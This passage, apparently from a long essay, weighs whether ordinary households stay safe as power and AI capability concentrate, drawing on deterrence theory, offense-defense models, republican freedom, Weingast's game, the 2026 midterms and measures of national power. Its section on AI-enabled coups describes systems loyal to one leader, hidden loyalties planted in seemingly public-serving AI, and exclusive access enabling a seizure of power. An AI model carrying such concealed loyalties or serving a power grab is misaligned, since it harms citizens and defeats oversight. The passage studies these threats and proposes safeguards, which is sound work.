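But a richer rival could spend more on finding the submarines. If it could sink nine in ten of them and shoot down half of the warheads fired by the rest, only 5 would get through. The small power would then need 400 warheads at sea to be sure of landing 20. Many arms controllers of the 1970s opposed weapons that sound defensive, such as missile shields for cities, because a state that no longer feared retaliation could attack.

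They also worried about missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. If destroying a missile in its silo takes two warheads, an attacker needs 200 single-warhead missiles to destroy 100 missiles, but only 20 if each carries ten warheads.

Jervis thought a state could cancel a rival's spending on a disarming strike by spending much less to protect its own weapons. If so, the weaker side can remain safe even as the gap in strength grows. But this holds only while hiding and shielding weapons costs less than finding and destroying them.

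Some strategists believed that a larger arsenal would help even if both sides could retaliate. The stronger side might destroy the other's missiles a few at a time, expecting the weaker side to accept the losses rather than cause both to be destroyed. Jervis answered that nobody would try this unless they were confident that the other side also thought a nuclear war could stay limited. He accepted that deterrence protects a homeland much better than it protects lesser interests. A small nuclear power may be safe from invasion and still lose a dispute over fishing rights.

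### When growth helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance between offense and defense changes as both sides invest more. They give the example of a wall. If it covers half a border, attackers can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. In 1940, the German army got past France's Maginot Line because France had not extended the fortifications along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

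They expect many conflicts to follow the same pattern. While both sides invest little, growth helps the attacker, who can put more force into the gaps. Once the defender can cover nearly everything, growth helps the defender. This happens if full protection at any one point stops an attack there, if the defender can eventually protect every point, and if an attacker who fails at every point fails altogether.

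One of their models concerns "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the people who could fix them have not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them. The attacker finds *A* flaws and the defenders find and fix *D*. If the two searches are independent, the expected number of zero days is

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Neither *A* nor *D* can exceed *N*, the total number of flaws. In this example *N* is 100. From each row to the next, the defenders' effort grows tenfold and the attacker's grows a hundredfold.

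| Defenders' effort | Attacker's effort | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 90 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0 |

The defenders fall further behind at every step. They are much less safe at first, but end up completely safe because they have fixed every flaw. A constant cost ratio could not produce this result.

The model is also encouraging for people with few resources. It treats everyone with an interest in fixing the software as one defender, so a household does not have to find any flaws itself. When a phone maker sends out a fix, its poorest customers get the same protection as its richest.

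But the model assumes that no new flaws appear. Software companies keep writing new code, so defenders can approach complete safety only if they remove flaws faster than programmers add them. An attacker may also need only one remaining flaw.

In other conflicts growth may never help the defender. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying it. On average, 9 percent of the missiles get through. The ship can expect about one hit if the enemy fires 10 missiles and nine if it fires 100, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors in the second case. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the ship could ever have a complete shield, since its interceptors would get in one another's way.

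Drones might allow such a shield, because they can hover, coordinate closely and fight several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones can help Taiwan defend itself against China by increasing an invader's losses and disrupting its supplies. They add that this depends on whether Taiwan can buy drones at a reasonable cost, keep producing them under pressure and adapt its military doctrine.

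The outlook for biological attack is less clear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists bioweapons among the dangers that could arrive quickly if AI compresses a century of research into a decade. A vaccine usually protects against only one disease, and an attacker can choose among many, so it is hard to vaccinate against every threat. Filtering indoor air could protect people from many airborne diseases at once, but only in places that have filters.

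### AI and computer security in 2026

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that AI was helping attackers more than defenders. Martin (2026) summarizes his reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's program can easily detect whether a break-in worked, and the attacker loses little if an attempt fails. A defender is changing a system that people are using, so a bad fix can cause the shutdown it was meant to prevent. Someone therefore has to consider each change and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down.

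Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the agency said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An earlier NCSC forecast had similarly expected AI to increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

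Defenders may not have to match attackers' growth, because installing a fix takes the same work whether one person or a thousand AI agents are looking for the flaw. But many organizations used to neglect such work without consequence. The NCSC says that AI can find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed.

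Cheaper attacks can also endanger people who weren't worth attacking before. If breaking into an account costs $1,000, a thief will ignore one that holds $300. If AI reduces the cost to $10, the same account is worth robbing. Its owner now needs protection that she could previously do without, even though she is no poorer or more careless than before.

The November statement covers only attacks the agency knew about. The agency found current tools easy to detect but warned that future ones might be stealthier, so it may have missed some quieter attacks. The agency's tone was more urgent by December. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in the most advanced models has changed the risks for all organizations.

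AI could also strengthen defenses by helping with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property and having a computer check the proof. Testing a program shows only that it works on the inputs somebody has tried, but a proof can cover every input up to a given size. If a proof rules out a certain kind of crash for all those inputs, an attacker cannot use them to cause one, no matter how much computing power the attacker has. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model requires this kind of complete coverage. Formal verification has traditionally been expensive. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. If AI models write the proofs, far more programs could have this protection.

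However, a proof covers only the properties that somebody has stated and proved. It does not stop an attacker who steals a password or finds a flaw in another part of the system. A computer can check the proofs, so people can benefit from them without trusting the company whose model wrote them.

How much time defenders have depends partly on who can use the best models. Suppose open-weight models, which anyone can download, are half a year behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If software makers get access to a new closed model when it appears, they have half a year to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something comparable. They have less time if attackers can use the closed model through a stolen account.

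The delay is less reassuring to someone who fears the companies or governments that control the best models, because they can use those models now, while a household that relies on open ones has to wait. Much of the NCSC's evidence concerns attackers using cheap open models, so it gives little indication of how well ordinary precautions would work against those companies or governments.

### When the other side controls what people depend on

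Locks and software fixes keep outsiders out, but they protect a household much less against someone who supplies what it needs. A lock stops a burglar but not a landlord who refuses to renew the lease, and securing a bank account against hackers does not stop the bank from closing it. In the valley with the canal, a fence would not protect a farmer from the upstream families, who could ruin him without setting foot on his land.

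Suppose a household handles its work, payments and messages through one company's AI system. Flawless software could stop a criminal from reading the messages, but it might not stop the company. The company could also raise its price or close the account without breaking through any defense, so comparing the costs of attack and defense reveals little about how safe the household is.

The household can still protect itself cheaply against being cut off, but it needs alternatives to the company. If it spends $3,000 a month and needs two months to switch to another company, savings of $6,000 will get it through, whether the first company is worth a billion dollars or a trillion. A downloaded open-weight model can also serve as a backup, since its developer cannot switch it off. A model somewhat behind the best may be good enough for household accounts or a letter to a landlord.

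Those alternatives disappear if one company controls all the providers, or if the household has no computer that can run the open model. To prevent whoever controls superintelligence from taking over, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend distributing data centers and the supply of computer chips across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. Spreading control this way would also give people more alternatives if one provider cut them off.

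Strong defenses can also protect the wrong side. In the First World War, the defender's advantage made it hard for Britain and France to push the German army out of the French territory it had taken. If controllers can protect their data centers as cheaply as households protect their phones, other people may be unable to take back control. Jervis warns that a state whose superior strength makes it invulnerable has a secure base from which to exploit weaker states.

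He also expects states to have more room to use other kinds of pressure where force is useless, though he thinks such pressure is rarely strong enough to threaten a major state's vital interests. A household that gets all its income and services from one company is much easier to pressure, because the company can threaten the household's vital interests just by ending its payments.

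## Whether law can protect those without power of their own

A household that lives on one company's payments has no power of its own over the company, but a law might stop the company from ending the payments without good reason. Courts and police can protect people too weak to defend themselves. But someone has to control the courts and police, and weak people are safe only if something restrains whoever controls them.

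### Weak under law, strong without it

Suppose a strong man lives where there is no law and wins 95 percent of his fights. If he has to fight five times a year, he has about a 23 percent chance of losing at least once in that time. A frail woman in a lawful town would lose any fight, but if her chance of being attacked is only 1 percent a year, she is much safer than he is.

If a woman's neighbor hires ten guards and later a hundred, she needs none of her own as long as the police can overpower them all and would come when she called. Her safety then depends on how strong the police are compared with the neighbor, and her own strength hardly matters.

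In Philip Pettit's republican theory, which is unrelated to the American party, freedom requires more than a low risk of harm. Lovett and Pettit (2019) hold in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that people are free to make a choice to the extent that nobody else has an "uncontrolled ability to interfere" in it. Interference includes force, penalties, threats and deception. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes for years, but only while the master stays kind, so the master still dominates him. By this standard, the tenant with the kind landlord may be secure, but she isn't free if he can evict her whenever he wants.

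No law can protect people completely, so Lovett and Pettit suggest a rough test of how much protection is enough. People should be able to look one another in the eye without reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere with them. A tenant with a firm lease and access to a reliable court may pass this test even if her landlord is a billionaire.

Lovett and Pettit apply the protection to basic liberties, such as speech and choice of residence, which all citizens can exercise at the same time. Everyone can therefore pass the test at once, so freedom in this sense is not a positional good.

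The test covers only fear of someone's power to interfere in one's choices. Lovett and Pettit say that a person may have reason to defer to someone with the deciding vote on her pay raise, but that this reason does not come from such a power. A recipient who lives on payments that a company can stop at will has more to lose than a raise. The company dominates her if stopping the payments counts as a penalty, but not if it counts only as the end of a gift. In either case, a legal right to the money would protect her better if someone enforced it.

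### Who commands the protectors

Hobbes's remedy for private violence was a sovereign whom his subjects could not punish. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke objected that this assumes people are foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He added that a man is much worse off under the arbitrary power of one person who commands 100,000 men than facing 100,000 separate men. A commander can order them all to attack him without their first having to find one another and agree to it.

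Pettit answers that the people must control the state, mainly by voting, protesting and going to court, and in the last resort by resisting a government that ignores them. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that this only moves the problem, because citizens who are strong enough together to overpower the government are also strong enough to overpower any one of them.

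Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, though none could alone. In the first version, one master wants to attack him and the other two are too kind to help. In the second, all three are kind. Simpson thinks the slave is dominated in both versions, because he goes unharmed only while his masters choose to spare him, and he has good reason to flatter them.

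Simpson's real-world example is a young Dalit, a member of a group that upper castes in India treated as untouchable, who draws water from a village well. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not several. Even if every villager has come to reject the caste system, only their own convictions stop them from attacking him together. On Pettit's theory, other people's goodwill isn't enough to make anyone free.

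Simpson argues that villagers can have the joint power to carry out an attack even if they have never planned one. If people on a beach can save a struggling swimmer by forming a human chain, it would be odd to say that they gain this power only when they link arms. The people's power to overthrow a government likewise exists before any revolution starts. So if unorganized groups have real power, everyone is dominated by their neighbors, and if such groups have none, nothing controls the state.

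Lovett and Pettit reply that some unorganized groups are ready to act and others are not. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of the people living nearby could overpower her. But even if two of them wanted to, they could not do it unless each knew that the other wanted to and both knew of a plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society it is risky even to ask, because the other person will probably be appalled. The neighbors have the potential to become dangerous to her, but they do not yet have the ability to attack.

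By contrast, a Black customer who walked into a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century faced a group that was ready to act. Everyone there knew that if one of them told him to leave, the others would help force him out, so they dominated him even if nobody said a word.

Citizens can be ready to resist their government without being ready to attack one another. Where people share constitutional norms, belong to groups that watch the government, and remember successful protests, they are likely to support someone who resists an abuse of power and condemn someone who proposes attacking an innocent neighbor. So the people's power over the state need not give them the same power over each individual.

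This is a good answer to the claim that domination is inescapable, but it makes freedom depend on what people expect of one another, and expectations can change. Lovett and Pettit grant that the slave with three kind masters may have reason to fear them, since any two could easily agree to act. They say he fears becoming dominated but is not dominated yet, a distinction that matters for their definition of freedom but does little to ease his fear.

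Simpson concludes that freedom depends on civic virtue because no institution can stop every group that might turn on someone. Lovett and Pettit put more weight on norms and institutions, but on both accounts a weak person relies on other citizens being unwilling to join an attack on her. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to settle the question.

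### What restrains the enforcers

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked how a few people manage to govern so many. He answered that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

But the governed are strong only if they act together, and each person may wait to see what the others do. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast modeled this problem as a game between a sovereign and two groups of citizens. The sovereign can violate the rights of one group, both or neither. The groups then decide at the same time whether to challenge him or acquiesce, and he loses power only if both challenge him.

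Suppose that staying in power is worth 2 to the sovereign and that each group starts with 8. A successful violation takes 3 from the victims and gives it to him. Challenging him costs a group 1, whether or not it works. If he violates only A's rights, the payoffs to the sovereign, A and B, in that order, are:

| | B acquiesces | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| A acquiesces | 5, 5, 8 | 5, 5, 7 |
| A challenges | 5, 4, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

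If they play only once, B does better to acquiesce whatever A does, because B is not the victim and challenging would lower its payoff by 1. A expects this and acquiesces too, since challenging alone would leave it with 4 instead of 5. The sovereign therefore gets 5 by attacking one group, compared with 2 for respecting both. If he attacks both, there are two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither group would gain by changing its choice alone. Either both challenge him and keep 7 each, or both acquiesce and keep 5 each.

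Lawful rule becomes possible when the sovereign and the groups deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each group helps the other as long as the other has always done the same, and any new sovereign faces the same groups. If B fails to help A, B saves 1 now, but the sovereign can then take 3 from B in every later round without A objecting. If there is always at least a one in four chance of another round, B does better to help. The sovereign knows that any violation would bring him down, so he respects both groups.

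But repetition doesn't guarantee this outcome. Another equilibrium is for the sovereign to rob A forever while B looks on. Weingast argues that citizens reach the better equilibrium only if they agree on what counts as a violation. If A sees a new police power as an outrage and B sees it as ordinary crime prevention, A will resist alone and lose. A constitution can help by stating limits that both groups recognize and expect each other to defend. Weingast's main historical example is England, where the Tories turned against James II after he attacked their interests as well as those of the rival Whigs. The two parties removed him in 1688 and then agreed on a list of things that no king was allowed to do.

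The sovereign can also pay one group not to defend the other. If he gives B 1 of the 3 he takes from A, B ends up with 9 a round, more than the 8 it would get if the groups protected each other. He keeps 4, which is still twice what he would get by ruling lawfully. If B trusts him to go on paying, it has no selfish reason to defend A. Lovett and Pettit similarly worry that citizens "bought off" by "bread and circuses" may not care enough to join a protest against abuses. Generous payments could therefore make recipients richer but less ready to defend one another. B is also less safe than it looks, because A may not come to its aid if the sovereign stops paying.

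On Weingast's account, comparative strength still matters under the rule of law, because citizens acting together have to be stronger than their rulers. An individual citizen, though, doesn't have to be stronger than her neighbor or the police.

### When enforcement needs no people

Hume thought that even an emperor had to care what his guards thought, and Arendt that only robot soldiers could free a ruler from needing people to carry out his violence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could do the work of officials as well as soldiers, so a small group might seize power without anyone else's cooperation.

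Suppose that in Weingast's game the sovereign's forces are machines that always obey him and can defeat both groups at once. If group A challenges him over a violation of its rights, it now ends up with 4 whether or not group B joins in, while acquiescing leaves it with 5. So neither group has any reason to resist, even if they agree completely about what the constitution says. The sovereign can rob both of them every round, and making both groups ten times richer would not help if his machines could still defeat them.

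Davidson and his coauthors identify three main dangers. First, leaders might deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally, such as military robots that obey even a president's illegal orders. Second, someone might build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public. Third, a few people might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

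80,000 Hours, a careers organization, points out in its survey *Extreme power concentration* that a coup may not need a large force. A few battalions have sometimes taken over a country after persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Mature democracies almost never suffer coups, but that record comes from a world in which coups needed many human helpers. 80,000 Hours also worries that military competition could push governments to deploy military AI systems before testing them properly, and that hidden loyalties in these systems might be hard to find even with careful testing.

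*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes remedies meant to replace the restraint that human helpers provided. Developers and governments would adopt rules against using AI to seize power, and train systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Independent experts would check models for hidden loyalties, and strong computer security would keep insiders from tampering with them. Several bodies would have access to powerful systems and oversee their use, so that no small group could command them alone. For example, a legislature could use AI as capable as the president's to examine what his agencies were doing.

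Machines that refused unlawful orders could protect people better than human soldiers do, since nobody could frighten or bribe them. Simpson, who thinks people always protect one another at their own discretion, suggests in passing that machines might one day protect people without a will of their own. But someone has to decide which orders the machines treat as unlawful, and someone can retrain them. If one person can do both, the machines offer little protection against that person. If changing the machines requires the consent of a court, a legislature and several rival developers, anyone who wants to misuse them will need other people's help again. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority may remove such safeguards when they become inconvenient.

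These safeguards could last. Most powerful people would lose from someone else's coup, so they have a selfish interest in preventing one. Competition among AI developers could also give many groups systems of similar strength.

### Living on what one owns

The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful about law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argued that people who worry about very capable robots should care more about whether everyone accepts the same law and less about whether the robots share their values. Someone choosing a country to retire to would want a pleasant, affordable place where nobody would rob him. He would not ask whether its people were weaker than he was, or how they answered surveys about their values. Hanson argued that people could live among far more capable machines in the same way, on income from what they own.

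Hanson thought the robots would have a reason to leave human property alone. If the same law protects people and keeps peace among the robots, they will hesitate to break it, because none of them could be sure the robbery would stop with humans. The argument does not require the robots to be kind or people to be strong. It also applies to human controllers, who rely on contracts and property law to deal with one another.

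People have often respected each other's property while robbing outsiders. American settlers had courts, deeds and mortgages among themselves even as their governments took land from Native Americans. In Weingast's model, this is the equilibrium in which the sovereign robs one group while the other acquiesces. For law to protect the recipients, the controllers would have to believe that an attack on them might lead to an attack on the controllers themselves, and a clear line between the two groups makes that easier to doubt.

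Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, counts Hanson's view among several hopes that people can stay well off whatever the AI cares about. Mohseni argues that these hopes fail once people have no leverage, meaning the AI does not need what they supply and they cannot harm its interests enough. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks broke down. If the stronger side can take much of what the weaker side already has, a peaceful agreement can leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met.

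In Mohseni's model, if AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, they need a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that neither needs nor cares about people will prefer an agreement that gives them more than a tenth over no agreement only if it would otherwise lose more than a tenth of what it could produce with all resources. Suppose people could destroy 20 units of output. That threat is enough if the AI could produce 100 units, but not if it could produce 1,000, because 20 units would then be only 2 percent. If resources had meanwhile become a hundred times as productive for people, however, they would need only 1 percent, and the threat would be enough again. In this model, falling behind therefore harms people if the fraction of the AI's output they could destroy shrinks faster than the share of resources they need.

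Mohseni adds that if AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it, so the same reasoning can apply to recipients and controllers. However, most of Mohseni's results treat the AI as a single party, while Hanson's argument relies on many parties, each of which might fear being the next victim. If one company controlled all the powerful systems, it would have no equals to fear, so Hanson's argument would give it no reason to respect anyone's property. The argument is much stronger if twenty rival companies control those systems.

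Even perfect respect for property might not protect everyone. People who own nothing would have no property to live on. Those who own something could still lose by lawful means if AI companies bid up the price of energy and land, which would benefit owners of land or shares in AI companies but not someone with a fixed income. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks most people may keep well-paid jobs, makes an exception for a world in which it is profitable to starve people and use the energy for more computing. Legislators can also change property law, so owners need some influence over them.

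### Votes and money in the 2026 midterms

Votes are one way to get that influence without being rich, though Rawls feared that wealth could make them worth much less. The American midterm elections of November 2026 offer some evidence about how well AI companies' money can sway elections. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the publication Transformer, found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly. The largest, Leading the Future, received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $25 million from each founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Hashim, the group lost the only competitive race it entered, for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts three competitive races in the general election, all of which the group lost.

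White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side in the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election.

The other side spent more, so these defeats do not show that votes beat money. By Gage's count, groups favoring stricter rules for AI spent $44.4 million, and the industry's groups spent $27.9 million. Anthropic, which develops some of the most capable models, gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the network that favors safety rules, so one group of controllers was helping to fund the campaign against another's candidates.

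Democrats also gained more than 40 House seats that year. The network Anthropic helped fund backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, so party seems to have mattered more than the network's support. Hashim thinks AI decided how people voted only in some local races and ballot measures.

Money may matter more in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports The Intercept's finding that the two main AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in a New York Democratic primary. Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI, lost. The total includes spending on his behalf, so it does not show that money defeated him.

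The local votes on data centers are better evidence, because people were deciding the issue itself. Gage reports that voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 measures in ten states. AI companies had far more money than the residents but still could not get what they wanted there.

But the companies and their backers could have spent much more. According to 80,000 Hours, the three richest men in the world together own about $1 trillion. One ten-thousandth of that is $100 million, more than the $72.3 million that all the AI groups in Gage's count spent. Money on this scale did not overcome a strong swing to one party in the election, but that result gives little idea of what a hundred times as much would do.

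Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger AI law early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. The president would still have to sign it, and regulators would need enough skill and computing power to check whether companies obeyed it.

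## Measuring power by shares and by absolute quantities

The AI industry's campaign groups accounted for 39 percent of all AI groups' spending on the 2026 midterms, by Gage's count. If every group had spent twice as much, the industry's groups could have bought about twice as many advertisements, but their share of the total would still have been 39 percent. Their power would therefore have doubled if measured in dollars but stayed the same if measured as a share.

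The choice of measure can determine, before anyone looks at the evidence, whether shared wealth can give everyone more power. If power is a share, growth cannot give everyone more of it, because shares always add up to one. Absolute quantities can all rise together, but they do not show whether a household with ten times as much as before now faces an opponent with a hundred times as much.

### An index built from shares

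Scholars of war most often measure national power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which goes back to work by David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey in 1972. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers 1816 to 2022 and has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, number of soldiers and military spending. A state's score for a given year is the average of its shares of the world totals for these components.

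A country with 18 percent of the world's people, 12 percent of its city dwellers, 12 percent of its soldiers and 6 percent of each of the other three components scores 0.10. If every country doubled all six components, this country would still score 0.10. If every other country doubled them while this one stayed the same, its score would fall to about 0.05.

A typing error shows how closely the scores depend on one another. One version of the data gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about 1 million. Correlates of War reports that correcting this number lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. The correction must also have raised the combined score of all other states by 0.06, although their own troop numbers stayed the same.

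A share index suited Singer and his colleagues, who wanted to know how the distribution of capabilities among the major powers was related to war. But CINC cannot show whether states' combined power grew between 1816 and 2022, because the index is calculated so that the scores add up to one in both years.

### What a country can spare

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley raised a different objection, which applies to both CINC and gross domestic product (GDP). Both count a country's resources without subtracting what it has to spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people, so they overrate poor countries with large populations. China's economy was much larger than Britain's in 1839, but Britain won the Opium War that began that year.

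Beckley proposed measuring power by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. Suppose one country has a billion people who each produce $2,000 a year, and another has 50 million who each produce $40,000. Both have a GDP of $2 trillion, but the second scores twenty times as high on this measure.

Multiplying is only a rough substitute for subtracting the costs. If each person needs $1,500 a year to live, the first country has $0.5 trillion to spare and the second has about $1.9 trillion, about four times as much rather than twenty times. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a newer measure called surplus domestic product, which subtracts the cost of bare subsistence from GDP.

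In Beckley's tests, his measure predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years better than the usual measures did. It also improved the fit of most of the recent studies in which he tried it. But predicting who wins tests how well a measure compares two sides, and a measure could pass that test without showing whether both sides had become more capable.

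Every country can raise its Beckley score at the same time. If a country's output doubles and its population stays the same, its score quadruples. However, the score is in dollars squared per person, a unit that means little by itself, so people use it mainly to compare countries. Comparing scores makes falling behind look worse than comparing output does. If one country's output grows tenfold and another's grows a hundredfold while their populations stay the same, the ratio of the second country's output to the first's grows by a factor of 10, but the ratio of their scores grows by a factor of 100.

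At least one current ranking uses the formula. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) applies it to forecasts for 2035 and gives the result 0.83 percent of the overall weight.

### How well capability ratios predict disputes

Researchers often turn CINC scores into a capability ratio, which is one state's score divided by the combined score of that state and its rival. If the two scores are 0.04 and 0.01, the first state has 80 percent of the pair's capabilities. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes, in which states threaten or use force against each other. They found it "barely better than random guessing".

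Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to find how best to predict dispute outcomes from the same data. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score estimates how likely a state would be to win a dispute with a particular rival. It predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio did. When they replaced the standard measure with this score in 18 other studies of pairs of states, it usually fit the results better, including results they had held back from the fitting.

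Since both measures use the same data, much of the problem must lie in how the capability ratio combines that data. CINC gives a tenth of the world's steel the same weight as a tenth of its soldiers, in every period and against every opponent, whereas the new score can vary these weights. But a score ten times as good as a very poor measure may still leave much unexplained. If the ratio removed 2 percent of a guesser's errors, for example, the new score would still leave 80 percent of them.

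The ratio's failure also does not prove that relative strength is unimportant. A state that expects certain defeat may give in before a dispute begins, so its surrender never enters the data. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study with their new score, they found that relative strength mattered strongly. Conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from existing arrangements was also much stronger. This suggests that the danger from a stronger party depends partly on how much it already gets without fighting.

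According to *The Balance of Power and War*, the main measures of national power all correlate strongly, so the choice between them is unlikely to make a large difference. This is compatible with Carroll and Kenkel's result, because measures that all rank the United States far above Tuvalu can still disagree about closely matched rivals.

The chapter also gives an example in which the way confrontations were counted mattered more than the measure of power. Using CINC scores from 1816 to 2014, it finds that a state is more likely to start a confrontation the stronger it is relative to the other state in a pair, but that unequal pairs have fewer confrontations than equal ones. Both findings could be true, although the chapter treats them as contradictory. Suppose that each state in an equal pair starts 2 confrontations a century, while in an unequal pair the stronger starts 2.5 and the weaker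 0.5. Relatively stronger states then start more confrontations, but the unequal pair has 3 in total, compared with 4 for the equal pair.

In this example, the weaker state gets into fewer confrontations than it would in an equal pair, but it is attacked more often. Someone who counted only confrontations would conclude that inequality made it safer. In the chapter's data, though, both effects are so small that the balance of power barely changes the chance of conflict.

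### Votes as influence and votes as a share of the prize

A party's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its power. Suppose three parties on a council have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The party with 50 votes can pass a motion with either of the others. The other two have only 50 votes between them, so they cannot pass anything without it. The party with 49 votes therefore has no more power than the party with 1.

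In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced an index that reflects this. Suppose the parties join in support of a motion one at a time, and the party whose votes bring the total to at least 51 gets the credit. The largest party gets it in four of the six possible orders, and each of the others gets it in one, so their Shapley-Shubik values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These values always add up to one, because exactly one party gets the credit in each order.

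Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover argued in *The Measurement of Voting Power* (1998) that researchers had confused two kinds of power. One is a voter's influence over whether a motion passes. The other is the share a voter can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide, such as cabinet seats. With 12 seats, the three parties might expect 8, 2 and 2 on the Shapley-Shubik values. Their expected shares must add up to 12 under any voting rule, whereas their influence has no fixed total.

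One can measure a party's influence as the probability that its votes decide the result when every other party votes by tossing a coin. The largest party decides the result unless both of the others vote no, which happens a quarter of the time, so its influence is 3/4. The party with 49 votes decides it only when the largest votes yes and the smallest votes no, so its influence is 1/4. By the same reasoning, the smallest party's influence is also 1/4.

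| Voting rule | Shapley-Shubik values | Influence of each party | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 49 and 1 votes, with 51 needed | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.25 |
| One vote each, with all three needed | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.75 |
| One vote each, with two needed | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 |

If a council of three equal parties switches from unanimity to majority rule, each party's influence doubles. The Shapley-Shubik values stay at a third each, so they don't show the change.

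A party that mainly wants to protect itself may still prefer the old rule, because it could then block any decision, including the one it fears most. Majority rule gives it more influence on average, but the other two parties can outvote it. The coin tosses also leave out which parties are willing to work together. If the two larger parties refused to vote together, the largest could pass something only with the support of the party with 1 vote.

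### Who owns AI computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

But everyone else had much more computing power than before. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 alone. Twenty-nine percent of the larger stock is at least 2.3 times as much computing power as 37 percent of the old one. An owner outside the five could therefore have run far larger programs even as its share shrank.

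Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, and their share had fallen over time. These figures leave out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's capacity. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's lower estimates. If five companies own 71 percent and Meta owns roughly 10 percent, the other four own about 61 percent. That includes Oracle's share, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google would together own less than that.

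Ownership also differs from use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented computing power to the cloud company that owns it, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers that own very little of what they use, barely appear in the ownership figures. When Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent a whole data center from its rival xAI, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, it gained the use of those chips without changing anyone's share of ownership. A renter decides how the chips are used during the lease, but the owner may be able to refuse to renew it.

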